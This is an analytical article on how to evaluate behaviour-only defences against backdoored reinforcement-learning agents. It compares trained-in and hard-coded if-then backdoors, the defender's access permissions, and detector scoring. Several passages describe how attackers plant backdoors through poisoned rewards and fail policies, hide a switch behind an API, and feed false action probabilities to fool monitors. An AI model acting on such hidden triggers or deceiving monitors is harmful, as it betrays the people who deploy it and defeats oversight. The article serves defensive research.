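# Evaluating Black-Box Defences Against Learned and Hard-Coded Backdoors in Reinforcement Learning Agents

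## Backdoored policies and defenders who see only behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by letting it act in an environment and rewarding the results. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes the agent act harmfully when a particular signal, the trigger, appears. The rest of the time, the agent acts normally. Published attacks go back to 2019. They matter because many people now use agents that somebody else trained, and ordinary testing does not reveal a dormant backdoor, since the agent plays about as well as a clean one.

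Several research groups have proposed defences that need only the agent's behaviour, without its code or parameters. To test such a defence, an evaluator has to plant backdoors and see how many it catches. The evaluator can train the harmful behaviour into the agent's neural network, or use an if-then rule to attach a second, harmful program to a clean agent. Guo and Huang (2026) found in *PolicyGuard* that several defences with some success against trained-in backdoors did no better than guessing against the if-then version.

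### A Pong agent from a third party

Pong is an early video game that simplifies table tennis, and researchers use it as a small test for learning agents. In the version described on the Farama Foundation's *Pong* page, the agent controls the right paddle, the computer controls the left, and each tries to get the ball past the other.

At each time step the agent receives an observation, here a colour image of the screen, 210 pixels high and 160 wide. The observation stands in for the state, meaning the situation the game is in, and papers in the field often use the two words interchangeably. The agent then picks one of six actions (do nothing, fire, right, left, or fire combined with either direction). The game moves to a new state and a reward follows: a point gained when the ball passes the opponent's paddle, a point lost when it passes the agent's own. The policy is the rule by which the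 agent chooses an action in each state, and in most current agents a neural network computes it. One game from start to finish is an episode, and the ordered record of its states and actions is a trajectory. Training adjusts the network so as to make the expected sum of rewards as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

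Someone who wants an agent that plays Pong can download one instead of training it. For example, Stable Baselines3's *PPO Agent playing PongNoFrameskip-v4* is available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, with training settings that specify 10 million time steps of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training algorithm. There is no reason to suspect that agent, but a less honest supplier could offer a similar one with a backdoor. A buyer might watch it win most of a hundred games and then put it to use. If the trigger never appeared in those games, the buyer would have learned nothing about the backdoor.

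### The piecewise definition

Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, wrote down a rule for such an agent that later papers, *PolicyGuard* among them, have kept as their definition:

$$\pi_{\text{backdoor}}(s)=\begin{cases}\pi_{\text{fail}}(s) & \text{if triggered}\\ \pi_{\text{clean}}(s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The clean policy $\pi_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary, well-trained player. The fail policy $\pi_{\text{fail}}$ plays to lose, either by making unsuitable moves or by bringing on defeat as fast as possible.

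The condition "if triggered" covers two situations. In some attacks, the attacker shows the trigger at every step until the agent fails. In others, the trigger appears briefly, and the agent keeps following the fail policy after it disappears. An evaluator has to settle which applies, because this determines which steps of a game count as backdoored.

### Triggers in the picture and triggers in an opponent's moves

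A perturbation-based trigger is a pattern that the attacker places in the agent's observation. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) demonstrated it in *TrojDRL* on six Atari games, including Pong. Their trigger was a 3×3 patch of pixels in the upper left corner of the screen. During training they stamped the patch on a small share of the states and changed the corresponding rewards. In the strongest version of the attack, they also overrode the agent's moves. On half of the stamped states they forced a chosen target action and set the reward to +1, and on the other half they forced a different action and set the reward to −1. The network learned that the target action was the best move whenever the patch was on screen. Stamping 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, could be enough. An untargeted variant, which rewarded random actions, needed more stamped states.

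With the patch present, the targeted agents took the target action 99% to 100% of the time. In Breakout, where the player loses a life by missing the ball, the backdoored agents lost a life after an average of 20 to 26 consecutive stamped states. A normally trained agent lasted 723 under the same patch. That last number is a control, and it shows that the patch does no harm by itself. Kiourti and colleagues made the comparison part of their definition of a successful attack, which has three conditions:

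- without the trigger, the backdoored agent earns nearly the same reward as a normal one;
- with the trigger, its reward falls as far as possible;
- the normal agent earns nearly the same reward with the trigger as without it.

The patch comes from work on image classifiers. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the evaluators in that research programme on backdoored models found TrojDRL so similar to the image backdoors they were already building that they switched to simpler tasks without images.

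To stamp a trigger onto pixels, an attacker must control what the agent observes. Wang and colleagues point out that attackers often lack this control. For example, an attacker can drive a car into the view of a self-driving car's camera but cannot make a landmark disappear from it. Their attack, BackdooRL, therefore uses an adversary-agent trigger, a sequence of actions by an opponent that the victim observes during normal play. They tested it in four two-player games in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, in which humanoid or four-legged "ant" bodies race, block each other's way or wrestle. The trigger was standing still, which looks less odd than a strange gesture but still differs from what a normal opponent does.

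To build the attack, Wang and colleagues first trained a fail policy by reversing the sign of the game's reward and adding a penalty for every step, so that it would lose quickly. Speed mattered because the victim has to remember the trigger after the opponent returns to normal play, and a network's memory fades over some hundreds of steps. They then recorded games in which the victim played to win against an ordinary opponent and games in which it saw the trigger and switched to losing. Finally, they trained a single LSTM, a network with memory, to imitate both kinds of game.

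| Game | Wins with trigger | Ties with trigger | Wins without trigger | Wins by a normal agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 23.8% | 2.4% | 49.9% | 51.0% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 9.9% | 69.3% | 47.1% | 47.4% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 17.0% | 0.0% | 49.9% | 49.5% |
| Sumo | 10.9% | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.5% |

The trigger lowered the victim's win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points. But in Run to Goal with humanoids, losses also fell, from 52.2% to 20.8%, when the trigger appeared, because most of the games ended in ties. An evaluator who counted only losses would conclude that the backdoor had improved the agent. In Sumo, the backdoored agent won somewhat less often than a normal one even when no trigger was present, so the backdoor was not completely hidden.

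The line between the two types of trigger is partly a matter of convention. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) treats a pixel patch as a trigger sequence of length one, so it can search for both types with the same method. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) divides triggers into instant and sequential ones. Its sequential class includes patterns of observations over several steps that involve no opponent, which fit neither TrojDRL nor BackdooRL well.

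Both attacks are also fairly old, and newer ones need less access or work on physical robots. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) still uses TrojDRL as a baseline, but its attack works without access to the agent's rewards, and the resulting agents misbehaved on real robotic hardware. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) demonstrates printable triggers on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. Yu and colleagues list SCAB, a 2025 attack that, like BackdooRL, works through legitimate moves in competitive games, so Guo and Huang's description of BackdooRL as the only existing attack for two-player games seems too strong.

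### Learned and hard-coded backdoors

A learned backdoor sits in the same network that produces the normal behaviour, as in TrojDRL and BackdooRL. A hard-coded backdoor leaves the clean network as it is and puts a switch in front of it:

```
if trigger_seen(history): action = fail_policy(state)
else:                     action = clean_policy(state)
return action
```

Wang and colleagues first wrote such a switch to generate the games that their network would imitate. They rejected it as a finished attack because a user who opened the program would notice the branch and the variable that records whether the trigger has appeared. Guo and Huang later used the switch itself as the attack. Their defender cannot open the program, so that objection no longer applies, and the attacker no longer has to train two conflicting behaviours into one network. That training is also one reason why the learned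 and hard-coded versions may not behave alike in every situation.

Guo and Huang call the embedded fail policy an "adversarial policy", a term that elsewhere often means an opponent trained to beat a fixed victim, with no backdoor involved. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), one such opponent had to stop a runner from reaching a finish line. It won 86% of its games without ever standing up, while a normal opponent won 47%. The runner had no backdoor, so an agent that collapses against a strange opponent does not necessarily contain one. The two senses share some history, because Wang and colleagues adapted the 2019 training procedure to produce their fail policy.

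### What the buyer can see, and when

How much a buyer can inspect depends on how the agent is delivered. The Stable Baselines3 player runs on public code, and its user can load and inspect the network's parameters. A hard-coded switch in such a package might be discovered. A learned backdoor would be much less likely to be, and Wang and colleagues assume that users can spot suspicious program structure but cannot find a backdoor among a network's parameters.

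Chen and colleagues mention that some suppliers offer an agent only through an API, a remote interface that takes an input and returns an output. A Pong player behind an API receives a screen image and sends back "left", and the buyer cannot tell whether one network or two produced that answer. Chen and colleagues add that some pre-trained models are so large that inspecting or retraining them is impractical even for someone who has the file. Access to an agent's behaviour but not its parameters is usually called black-box access. Papers differ on what else this includes, such as the probabilities behind each action or a simulator to practise in, so every evaluation has to state what it allows.

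A defender with black-box access can look for a backdoor before deployment or at run time, and these are different problems. Before deployment, the defender has to determine whether the agent contains a backdoor, and has time and a safe place to experiment. But the attacker is not there to show the trigger, so the defender has to find it, or at least something that sets off the same behaviour. In *PolicyCleanse*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) do this by training an opponent to make the suspect agent fail.

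At run time the question concerns the present moment: is the agent following its fail policy now? Here the attacker supplies the trigger, and the defender only has to notice the change, but has to notice it fast. Guo and colleagues found that the rewards of a triggered agent gave a reliable signal only after some 40 steps. Guo and Huang report that their backdoored agents typically needed at least seven harmful steps in a row to fail in Atari games, and ten in MuJoCo. A monitor that waits for the reward to drop may well be too late. (The label "test-time defence" does not settle which problem a paper addresses. Chen and colleagues apply it to any method that avoids retraining the agent, including a search before deployment, while Guo and Huang mean detection during deployment.)

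### Scoring a detector

Many detectors score how suspicious each case looks, where a case is an agent or a single step, and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of backdoored cases that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign cases that it flags.

Suppose a monitor scores nine steps of a Pong game. Four of them are backdoored and score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The other five are benign and score 0.7, 0.5, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. The two rates then depend on where the defender sets the threshold:

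| Alarm above | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0/5 = 0.00 |
| 0.55 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.40 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes, and the area under it equals the probability that a random backdoored case scores above a random benign one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one backdoored and one benign step. The backdoored scores 0.9 and 0.8 are each higher than all five benign scores, 0.6 is higher than four and 0.3 is higher than three, so 17 pairs are ranked correctly and the AUROC is 17/20 = 0.85. A perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A detector that gives every case the same score also gets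 exactly 0.5, because ties count as half.

A deployed monitor runs at one threshold, however, and a monitor with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Guo and Huang report that their monitor achieved an AUROC of 0.843 on Pong against Q-Inception, a 2025 backdoor attack, with a true positive rate of 0.753 and a false positive rate of 0.101. At that false positive rate, a 200-step game with no trigger would produce about 20 alarms.

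## Deciding what the defender and the attacker may do

Two buyers of the same Pong agent can both have black-box access but be able to do very different things with it. One can only run the agent and record the screen and the paddle's movements. The other has a copy of the game, and can play the agent millions of times, choose every move the opponent makes, rewind at will and read the score after each step. A defence that suits the second buyer may be useless to the first, so an evaluator has to decide on each permission separately, for the attacker as well as the defender.

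### What the defender can read from the agent

The most generous permission is access to the network's parameters, which lets a defender watch individual neurons respond, calculate which small change to the input would most change the output, and retrain the network. Some defences also use the value network, a second network that many algorithms train alongside the policy to estimate how much more reward the agent will collect from a given state. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023, a different group from the one behind Plan2Cleanse) uses it to find triggers. A value network trained on the attacker's rewards gives triggered states high estimates, so BIRD searches for the change to the observation that raises the estimate most. But an agent can play without its value network, so a supplier need not ship it, and Guo and colleagues assumed that a defender using PolicyCleanse would not have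 it.

A defender who can't read the agent's parameters may still be able to read its action probabilities. A policy network for a game like Pong usually computes a probability for each action, and the program then uses these to pick an action. Suppose the agent gives "left" a probability of 0.70 at an ordinary step and 0.45 at a suspicious one, where no other action exceeds 0.40. If the program always picks the most probable action, it plays "left" both times, and only a defender who reads the probabilities can see that anything changed. BehaviorGuard reads them at every step, and STRIP, a defence first developed for image classifiers, also needs them.

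A defender who sees only the chosen actions can sometimes work the probabilities out. If the program draws its action at random, the defender can show it the same state $n$ times and count the answers. The standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

so for $p = 0.70$ a hundred repetitions give an error of about 0.046. That is enough to tell 0.70 from 0.45. The trick fails if the program always takes the most probable action, or if the agent remembers earlier inputs and the defender cannot clear its memory. It also requires the right to choose what the agent sees, which is a separate permission.

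Several defences need to change what the agent sees, even though they never look inside it. SCALE-UP, another method for image classifiers, needs only the chosen action, but it must show the agent altered copies of the picture. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) filters every observation before the agent receives it. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies a similar filter to control programs in mobile-phone networks, without changing the policy itself. To use such a filter, the defender must be able to intercept the data passing from the sensors to the agent. BehaviorGuard's repair step replaces suspicious actions before they take effect, so it requires the defender to intercept the agent's output. The owner of a sealed robot may be unable to intercept either the sensor data or the actions.

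### Rewards, simulators and opponents

Rewards come from the environment, so a buyer with a copy of Pong can read them, but the owner of a delivery robot may have no score to read. PolicyCleanse, Plan2Cleanse, BIRD and SHINE all use rewards to recognise failure. SHINE looks for triggers in games the agent has lost. Yu and colleagues object that rewards can look normal while a backdoor is active, and a defence that relies on them will then miss it.

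Defences differ in how far they need to rewind the simulator. PolicyCleanse only needs to restart games from a chosen random seed, a number that fixes the starting conditions. Guo and colleagues trained a separate opponent for each seed, since the starting position can affect whether the backdoor fires. With three or more seeds they caught every backdoored agent they tried, but with one seed their accuracy fell to about 80% in three of the games. Plan2Cleanse searches a tree of possible moves and compares many continuations of the same position, so the simulator must be able to return to that position or replay the moves that led to it.

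Restoring an earlier game state does not necessarily restore the agent's memory. The BackdooRL victim stores what it has seen in its network's memory, and a hard-coded agent may keep a variable that records whether the trigger has appeared. Plan2Cleanse (Chen et al.) avoids this problem by treating the trigger's status as part of the state. This assumption may not hold behind an API, because the defender can reposition the ball and paddles while the server keeps the agent's memory of the previous attempt, so one test sequence could affect the next. An evaluator should specify whether a reset clears the agent's memory and whether the defender can save and later restore that memory.

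In two-player games, the defender may also control the opponent. In PolicyCleanse, the opponent acts for 10 steps against a humanoid or 40 against an ant, then does nothing for 50 steps while the defender adds up the suspect agent's rewards. The defender can do this in a test, where it supplies the opponent, but not after deployment, when someone else controls the opponent.

Another permission is how much of a game the defender may see. SHINE uses complete games, including what happened after a suspicious step, but a monitor that has to intervene before the agent fails can use only the steps so far. PolicyGuard joins the game so far to the later parts of recorded games, so it can score a step without waiting for the real ending.

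### The clean environment

Many defences need a period in which the defender knows that the agent is behaving normally. They get it from a clean environment, where the attacker does not show the trigger. This assumes that the trigger never appears, that nobody has tampered with the simulator, and that play in the simulator resembles play after deployment. The defender cannot directly check that the trigger never appears without knowing what it is. In BackdooRL the trigger was an opponent standing still, which an ordinary opponent might do by accident.

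Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SHINE*, reject the assumption. Their example is a self-driving car, whose owner would need a simulator of real roads and traffic. Most owners would need a specialist firm to build one, and once the firm released it, attackers could use it too. In the Plan2Cleanse paper, Chen and colleagues reply in part that engineers in safety-critical fields already test agents in simulators, and that detailed virtual copies of robots, factories and networks are becoming more common. This is a good argument where such a copy exists, but it supports the claim that defenders have a simulator more than the claim that the simulator is clean. Guo and Huang, whose PolicyGuard depends on a clean environment, concede that one may not be available when deployment differs a lot from the test conditions.

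The amount of clean play also varies. PolicyGuard uses 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps, or as many as 4 million steps. That is up to two-fifths of the training behind the Stable Baselines3 Pong player. A buyer who can collect that much scored play is not far from being able to train an agent. For Provable Defense, Bharti and colleagues prove that the filtered agent comes within $\epsilon$ of the best possible performance if the number of clean interactions is of order

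$$\frac{D}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\epsilon^2}$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions in the state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this by 10,000, and halving $\epsilon$ multiplies it by four. The guarantee therefore becomes expensive in games where distant rewards matter, although Bharti and colleagues report that the method also did well in experiments on two Atari games.

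Instead of a clean environment, SHINE needs games in which the trigger appeared and the agent failed, so it can only be used after an attack. Yuan and colleagues call this a postmortem defence and report that 20 failed games were enough, even when the trigger appeared "very infrequently". They define that as a probability of 0.1 at each time step, which would mean about 20 triggers in a 200-step game. An attacker who used the trigger once and then waited would leave the defence much less data.

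Full access to the network does not solve this problem, because having the parameters does not by itself give a defender examples of the trigger. In practice, these examples come from deliberate attempts to provoke the agent or from an investigation after an incident. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) separates the question of whether a defender can obtain representative examples from the question of how hard it is to reconstruct the trigger from them. An evaluator who gives a defence some triggered games is giving it something many real defenders lack, regardless of its access to the network.

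### What eleven defences need

The table covers the defences that appear in the main comparisons. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct a trigger from a trained network, and B3D does the same without access to the network's internals. Both come from image classification, as do STRIP and SCALE-UP, so the rows for these four describe the versions that Guo and Huang adapted to games. Each of the other rows follows the paper that introduced the defence.

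| Defence | Reads from the agent | Other permissions | Clean runs | Retrains the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Action probabilities and neuron activations | Alter observations | Yes | Not for detection |
| B3D | Chosen actions | Alter observations | Yes | No |
| STRIP | Action probabilities | Alter observations | Yes | No |
| SCALE-UP | Chosen actions | Alter observations | Yes | No |
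| PolicyCleanse | Chosen actions | Rewards, restarts, control of the opponent | No, but the defender supplies the opponent | Only for repair |
| Provable Defense | Chosen actions | Filter every observation | Yes | No |
| BIRD | Policy and value networks | Rewards, alter observations | Yes | For repair |
| SHINE | Policy network | Rewards, whole games, some of them with the trigger | No | For repair |
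| Plan2Cleanse | Chosen actions | Rewards, simulator, control of the opponent or patch | No | No |
| BehaviorGuard | Action probabilities | Override actions, for repair | Yes | No |
| PolicyGuard | Chosen actions | Final rewards while fitting its model | Yes, 20,000 episodes | No |

Published labels disagree with several of these entries. Chen and colleagues, in their comparison of defences, mark PolicyCleanse as requiring the agent's parameters, while Guo and colleagues write that it does not. The two descriptions refer to different stages. PolicyCleanse detects a backdoor by freezing the suspect agent and training only the opponent, but it repairs the agent by retraining its network on corrected games, which requires the parameters. A test of detection alone can therefore fairly include PolicyCleanse among the black-box methods.

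Descriptions of Neural Cleanse differ on what access it needs. Chen and colleagues list it with black-box methods in their discussion of earlier work but mark it as needing parameters in their table. Guo and Huang say that it needs probabilities, but they also report that, when they ran it, it identified suspicious states by comparing neuron activations, which a defender can see only from inside the network. The stricter label, needing parameters, therefore fits what they did.

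Guo and Huang also describe every method in their comparison except STRIP and Neural Cleanse as relying solely on pairs of states and actions. This is accurate for PolicyGuard at run time, when it scores each step from what the agent saw and did. But Guo and Huang first fit its statistical model to predict the final reward of each clean episode, so the defender also needs rewards. It is unclear which agents played these episodes. Guo and Huang describe them as the suspect agent's own normal games, but also report that they kept the evaluated policies separate from the ones used to fit the model. If the episodes must come from the suspect agent, the defender has to run it for 20,000 games; if not, the defender needs to have other agents for the same game.

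The description fits SHINE even less well. To find the trigger, SHINE hides parts of the observation and adjusts the mask until the agent's action depends on as little of the observation as possible. Yuan and colleagues do this with gradients through the policy network, which they then retrain. Guo and Huang used SHINE only to score steps, which needs less access to the network, and they let it see complete episodes. They list it among the defences that assume a clean environment, which contradicts Yuan and colleagues, and state that none of the baselines could access the backdoor signals, so SHINE lacked the failed games it normally learns from. Their scores are therefore for a modified SHINE, which had more information than PolicyGuard because it saw complete episodes, but less than Yuan and colleagues intended because it had no failed games.

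BehaviorGuard measures how far an agent's action probabilities drift from an average over clean runs, but it is ambiguous which agent produces those runs. Yu and colleagues claim that a backdoored policy drifts even when no trigger is present. If the clean runs come from the suspect agent, the average already includes any permanent drift, and the defence can detect only further change. If they come from an agent known to be clean, the comparison could reveal permanent drift, but a defender who owns such an agent might use it instead of the suspect one. An evaluator should say which agent supplied the baseline.

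### What the attacker controls

Assumptions about the attacker vary just as much. At one extreme, Yu and colleagues give the attacker complete control of the training process, the data and the rewards. TrojDRL needs only part of that control, and the attack in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* works without access to the rewards. Other attacks take place after training. InfrectroRL, a 2025 attack by Chen and colleagues, plants a backdoor by editing the trained network's parameters and uses no training data. A buyer therefore has to trust everyone who handled the network file after training, as well as the people who trained the agent.

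An attacker who runs the whole served program has the most freedom. An API operator can keep two networks and a switch on the server, along with any record of past inputs that the switch needs. Guo and Huang argue that a hard-coded attack is practical and stealthy in this setting, which is hard to dispute because the attack needs almost no skill beyond training a good player and a bad one. They report no actual case, so their argument shows that the attack is feasible but not how common it is.

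The operator also controls the server's replies. If these include action probabilities, the server can take the action from the fail policy and the probabilities from the clean one. The attacker would then be choosing the probabilities that STRIP and BehaviorGuard use. A defender might catch the mismatch by comparing the reported probabilities with the actions over many games, but a backdoor that needs seven bad steps leaves few mismatches to find. The action is harder to fake because it moves the paddle, and a defender who runs the game can observe the rewards independently. Probabilities from a hostile server are therefore weaker evidence than those from a network running on the defender's own machine.

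Hard-coding loses its advantage when the buyer receives readable code and weights, because the buyer can then see the switch and a second set of parameters with no obvious purpose. A sealed program that the buyer runs locally, for example on a robot's computer, falls between readable code and a metered API. The buyer cannot easily read it, but can start many copies, clear their memory and test them for as long as necessary. This access is much better for trigger search than a metered API, although both count as black boxes.

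An evaluation should also state what the attacker may do after deployment. Guo and Huang allow any trigger in any episode. Other papers consider more limited attackers. Yuan and colleagues assume a single backdoor and, for patches, a fixed shape and location. The guarantee for Provable Defense assumes that the trigger lies in a restricted part of the space of possible observations. In the BIRD paper, Chen and colleagues assume that a patch changes only what the agent sees, so the ball and paddles keep moving according to their true positions. Results under these limits are informative about attackers who stay within them.

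### The same permissions for every defence

In a fair comparison, the evaluator writes down each permission, gives every defence the same ones, and reports separately any defence that needs more. The permissions include quantities, so if PolicyGuard may use 20,000 clean episodes, BehaviorGuard may use the same 20,000 to calculate its averages. An evaluator who changes a defence to fit the rules should present the result as a variant, as Guo and Huang did when they replaced Neural Cleanse with B3D for the hard-coded attacks.

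A defender who strictly sees only states and actions can run none of the eleven defences as published. PolicyGuard comes closest, but it needs final rewards and a clean period. The defender can work out the rewards from the states in Pong, by seeing when the ball passes a paddle, and in You Shall Not Pass, by seeing whether the runner crossed the line. The evaluator can therefore keep the restriction if the rules of the game are public, and should add that the defender may record 20,000 clean episodes and must judge each step from the past alone. PolicyGuard then qualifies, provided the defender fits it using only the rewards worked out from the states.

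The remaining defences go in separate groups. In this table, each row keeps the permissions of the rows above it.

| Added permission | Defences that can now run |
|---|---|
| States, actions, public rules and clean recordings | PolicyGuard |
| Alter what the agent sees | B3D, SCALE-UP, Provable Defense |
| Read action probabilities | STRIP, BehaviorGuard |
| Use a simulator and control the opponent or patch | PolicyCleanse (detection), Plan2Cleanse |
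| Read and change the policy network | Neural Cleanse |
| Study failed games that contain the trigger | SHINE |
| Read the value network | BIRD |

Provable Defense cleans the observations without deciding whether the agent has a backdoor. It can therefore be compared with other defences on how well the protected agent plays, but it has no detection score.

Under this arrangement, STRIP's scores against the learned patch attacks, which are better than PolicyGuard's, would appear in a separate group. Guo and Huang mention the difference in access in a caption, but they print the scores in one column, where a reader could easily take STRIP for the better choice even though a buyer who cannot see probabilities cannot use it.

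The evaluator also has to choose an attack that suits the defender's access. A hard-coded switch is a reasonable attack for testing defences in the first four rows, where the defender cannot open the program. From the fifth row down, the defender can look inside the agent, so a fair test would have to let the defender search for the if-then branch before running any detector.

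## Building learned and hard-coded versions of the same backdoor

If a defence catches a learned backdoor but misses a hard-coded one, an evaluator can't easily tell why unless the two agents differ in little besides their implementation. They tend to differ in several other ways, because an if-then rule does exactly what the programmer wrote, while training only pushes a network towards what the attacker wanted.

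### Training the backdoor in

The usual way to make a learned backdoor is to mix poisoned experience into ordinary training. Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoors in DRL*, ran ten copies of a game side by side, eight clean and two poisoned. In LavaWorld, the simplest of their games, the agent crosses a grid to reach a green square while avoiding lava. In the poisoned copies, the agent's observations contained a trigger, and the reward was reversed so that the agent was rewarded for walking into lava instead of reaching the green square. They stopped training once the agent reached the goal in more than 98% of clean games and walked into lava in more than 95% of triggered ones.

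The poisoned reward has to compete with whatever else the agent can earn. Suppose that, as in TrojDRL, the target action earns a fixed reward $c$ in a triggered state and every other action earns $-c$. If the target action leads to a future worth $V_1$ and the best alternative to one worth $V_2$, the agent learns to obey the trigger only when

$$2c > \gamma\,(V_2 - V_1)$$

Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, construct one small game in which a fixed reward fails in this way, and another in which it harms normal play because the agent takes a longer route to collect extra poisoned rewards. After an episode ends, their own attack estimates each state's value from the recorded rewards. It then subtracts the estimated future value from the reward at the triggered step, so that only the immediate action counts, and adjusts the previous step's reward to keep the value of ordinary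 states unchanged. They prove that in an idealised version of this scheme, the best policy always takes the target action in triggered states and plays as well as possible in all others.

This training produces a policy that fits the piecewise definition of a backdoor, but the proof covers only ordinary observations and observations with the full trigger. It doesn't cover a screen with half the patch, or with the patch in the wrong corner, where the network will still act but nobody has specified how.

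For triggers in an opponent's moves, the evaluator can follow BackdooRL and train the network to imitate recorded games. Guo and colleagues did this with a 25-step trigger for their PolicyCleanse tests and poisoned at least 20% of the games. The method failed for Sumo with ant bodies. The agents mostly stood still, so the games were very long and many ended in ties.

Failures like this are common. In a wider set of runs by Ashcraft and colleagues, 242 of 450 LavaWorld agents reached 95% success on the triggered task. In a harder version, where the trigger is a cross of lava squares that could also occur by chance, only 99 of 741 did, although all 496 clean agents learned the ordinary game. In a task with a simulated wheeled robot, 239 of 240 did. An attacker can discard the failed agents, so an evaluator may too, but the evaluator should report how many failed and what threshold the remaining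 agents had to pass, since the threshold partly determines how reliably the tested backdoors fire.

### Writing the switch

A hard-coded backdoor needs a clean policy, a fail policy, a test that recognises the trigger, and a rule for how long the switch stays on:

```
if trigger_test(history): steps_left = hold
clean_action = clean_policy(observation)
fail_action  = fail_policy(observation)
if steps_left > 0:
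    steps_left = steps_left - 1
    return fail_action
return clean_action
```

Both policies process every observation, even when only one of them acts, because either may be a network with memory that must be updated at every step. If `hold` is 1, the agent misbehaves only while the test detects the trigger. If `hold` is very large, the agent misbehaves until the game ends. In the backdoor defined in *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), the victim performs a set number of harmful actions once the trigger sequence is complete, then plays normally again.

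Guo and Huang's rule has no memory: the fail policy acts whenever the trigger is present. Under their schedule, this is equivalent to a permanent switch, because the trigger starts with probability 0.2 at each step and then stays until the game ends. The chance that it has started within ten steps is $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89%, so most games are triggered almost from the beginning. Since the trigger never disappears once it has started, these tests cannot show whether the learned and hard-coded versions differ in how they would behave after it disappeared.

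To detect a patch, the program only has to compare a few pixels with a stored pattern. Detecting a trigger made of an opponent's moves is harder. Guo and Huang drew their trigger actions at random from the ranges of possible motor commands, which have 8 dimensions for ants and 17 for humanoids. The victim sees the opponent's body but not its commands. If the switch reads the commands directly from the simulator, the hard-coded agent has information that the learned one lacks. If the switch has to infer the commands, it needs some tolerance. The paper does not describe which kind of test Guo and Huang used. Even with a generous tolerance, accidental activation is very unlikely. If every command must fall within a band one-tenth as wide as its range, a random humanoid action passes at a single step with probability $10^{-17}$.

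### Why identical behaviour must get identical scores

Call everything the agent has observed and done up to step $t$, including the current observation, its history $h_t$. Suppose a learned agent and a hard-coded one give every action the same probability after every possible history. A defender tests one of them and may choose each observation in the light of earlier answers. The probability of any complete record of observations and actions is then

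$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(o_t \mid o_1,a_1,\ldots,o_{t-1},a_{t-1})\;\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$$

The first factor depends on the game and the defender's choices, and the second depends on the agent. Both factors are the same for the two agents, so the records have the same distribution, and so do any rewards that the game calculates from them. A detector that uses only these records must therefore score the two agents alike, apart from chance differences, whether a network or an if-then rule produced the actions.

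The argument also limits how far the scores can differ when the agents are only nearly identical. Let $\delta$ be the share of backdoored test cases that include a history on which the two agents behave differently. With the same fitted detector and benign cases, the AUROC can change by at most $\delta$, because the records are indistinguishable until such a history occurs. If the AUROC falls by 0.3 when the evaluator swaps the learned agent for the hard-coded one, either at least 30% of the backdoored cases involved different behaviour, or the detector's input included something besides behaviour.

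That something could be neuron activations, or action probabilities, which can differ even when the chosen actions are the same. The switch might also be detectable from its response time, because it runs two networks.

Guo and Huang attribute the failure of several defences against hard-coded backdoors to the fact that such backdoors bypass the learned parameters and involve no optimisation. This could explain why a method that compares neuron activations fails, but it does not fully explain why PolicyCleanse does, because its detection stage never uses those parameters. Hard-coding can defeat PolicyCleanse only by changing how the suspect agent responds to the defender's opponents.

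### How the two versions come to behave differently

The most important difference is probably the size of the activation set, meaning all the inputs or histories on which the backdoor fires. Guo and colleagues compared the real triggers with "pseudo triggers", the sequences of moves that PolicyCleanse's opponents discovered. The two looked alike in only some games, but both made the agent's rewards collapse in a similar way. Within 2,000 rounds of training, they found pseudo triggers from at least 11.6% of starting positions for ants and 36.6% for humanoids, but none for benign agents. Even the attacker's own trigger may not be the most effective one, since ants trained on a 25-step trigger responded best to one of 40 steps.

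A learned backdoor may also respond to part of its trigger. If half the trigger makes the agent perform worse, a search guided by the agent's rewards can detect the drop and build on that half. A hard-coded switch that tests for the exact trigger doesn't change the rewards until the whole trigger appears.

Agents with learned backdoors also fail when nobody intended to trigger them. Guo and colleagues found that their humanoid Sumo agents often collapsed against any opponent that behaved unusually, including an untrained one. They suspect the agents had adapted too closely to normal opponents. It is debatable whether such a collapse counts as the backdoor firing or ordinary incompetence, and only comparison with a similar clean agent can settle it. Guo and colleagues' clean agents for Run to Goal and You Shall Not Pass were networks without memory, whereas every backdoored agent was an LSTM,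 so some of the difference between the two groups could come from the type of network.

Differences in reliability, by contrast, can make hard-coded backdoors look easier to detect. The backdoored agents that Ashcraft and colleagues selected in the harder lava game responded correctly to the trigger in 93% of games, while a hard-coded switch fires every time its test recognises the trigger. If 7% of the cases labelled as backdoored look exactly like benign ones, even a perfect behavioural detector can only guess on those, and its AUROC cannot exceed $0.93 + 0.07 \times 0.5 = 0.965$. The evaluator would need to check for this effect before concluding that hard-coded backdoors are easier to detect.

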